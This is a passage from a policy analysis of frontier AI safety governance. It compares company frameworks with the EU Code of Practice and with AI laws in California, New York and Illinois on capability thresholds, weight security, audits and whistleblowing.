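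The same framework also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards that other developers are publicly known to use. The three conditions for formally adjusting the requirements, including the public acknowledgement, do not apply to this judgement.

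Anthropic's 2025 policy and Google DeepMind's framework also let each company consider its competitors' protections when setting its own.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, contains a related exception. It exempts a model from the security commitments if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is easier to justify than OpenAI's clause because it depends on what a thief could already get for free. But the exemption does not specify which capabilities to compare, and a model can be worse than an open one overall but better at virology.

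### What European law adds

Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways, but the Code is the most detailed account of what the law requires.

The Code comes close to making precaution a duty. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements to the model after testing, tests that failed to draw out its abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around. An inconclusive test is not enough by itself, so the signatory has to add protections, restrict the release or find better evidence. Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

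The developer still chooses the size of the margin and defines its own risk tiers, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. This requirement resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the next level in advance, and it could lead to the same argument about whether a company that activates protections as a precaution has "reached" a tier.

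The Code offers lighter treatment for a model that is about as safe as a "safe reference model". Any model already on the market when the Code appeared on 10 July 2025 can serve as one, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Grok 4, released on 9 July, meets the date requirement. A company that had declared doubts about its model would find it harder to meet the condition on risks than one that had never investigated, so the Code may give developers a reason not to investigate.

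For weight security, signatories have to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI among the signatories. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had described the attackers only in general terms, as "external and internal adversaries". The Code also lists specific measures:

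- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encryption of stored weights
- background checks on people who might get access to them
- limits on the rate of output from systems that can reach them

A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same goals. It needs regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company itself makes that judgement. Its reports go to the EU's AI Office under confidentiality rules, so a regulator can examine details that the public never sees.

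The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and used it within the month. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) that the Commission had asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how much access they give outside evaluators. A company that ignores repeated requests can be fined, and failure to comply with the Act can cost up to 3% of annual turnover.

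It is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about security. Euractiv reported that more than 30 received questions about copyright, while Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gave the same total for copyright and security together. The Commission did not name the companies. In October it was still reviewing their replies, and Arab48 noted that a request for information does not establish a breach.

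The law also leaves a gap by giving models released before 2 August 2025 a transitional period. Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Deep Think all launched before that date, Deep Think by one day. GPT-5 launched five days after it.

### What the American states require

California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their precautions but largely lets them choose what those precautions are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises the duty as greater transparency about how a company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the published framework must also cover how the company protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". A developer that excludes some insiders therefore still has to address protection from internal parties. However, Future of Privacy Forum's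 *California's SB 53* explains that developers can remove details to protect their cybersecurity.

SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks. This could make their existing promises firmer, but it also gives them a reason to write vaguely, which could weaken future promises. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had made a fairly specific promise. A company that had promised "appropriate" safeguards would have been much harder to accuse.

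New York's legislature first passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes that version as requiring companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that test, a court could have asked whether it was reasonable to release a model whose dangerous capabilities could not be ruled out, whatever the company had promised in its framework. New York later amended the act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended version as sharing a template with California's law.

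Illinois added outside audits through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect in January 2027, and from January 2028 large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The revenue threshold for a large developer is $500 million a year, and only the state, not private citizens, can enforce the law, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

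Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. For weight security, this could be a large improvement because an auditor can see access lists and exceptions that outsiders cannot. But a compliance audit may establish only that a company followed its own framework, so a company whose framework requires little can pass even if its weights are easy to steal.

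### Deadlines, audits and protected reporting

A deadline for a final determination would give a company more reason to keep seeking the answer. By a set date, the company would have to rule the capability in or out, or publish what evidence it still lacks. The deadline could follow the Code's existing schedule, under which developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A deadline alone would not have settled the question about Opus 4, because the results of the relevant laboratory trial came out nine months after the model's launch. The rule therefore also has to specify what happens if the date passes without an answer.

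METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) cites the precautionary decisions on Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Deep Think. A developer that adopted this template would presume that any model with scores similar to theirs on biological tests had reached the dangerous tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, showed otherwise. The developer would need security at RAND's SL3 before developing such a model and could not publish the weights. METR offers the template as an example, not necessarily as its ideal policy.

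Under this presumption, one company's doubt about its own model would also affect companies with similar models. Grok 4 had virology scores close to those of models OpenAI treated as High, so xAI would have needed contrary evidence to keep it in a lower tier. The main drawback is that nearly every leading model now passes the quick biology tests, so the presumption would soon cover all of them, including some that may be harmless, until somebody paid for a better study.

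Audits would be more useful if they tested whether the security works, not just whether the paperwork is complete. A developer could let a skilled outside team try to reach the weights within an agreed budget and time limit, then publish which class of attacker the team imitated and whether it succeeded. A thief would learn very little from this. OpenAI's 2025 framework already requires regular third-party audits of its security controls for High models and periodic public summaries, so OpenAI would mainly have to make the summaries specific enough to compare.

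Someone also has to set the standard that auditors use. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. A company could not then narrow the standard on its own shortly before a launch, though a public agency would probably take longer than a company to fix a requirement that turned out to be useless.

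In Europe, the Future of Life Institute backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and called for a protected channel for anonymous whistleblowers. The channel could matter most for weight security, because the people who know about a forgotten exception or an unread approval request usually work for the developer.
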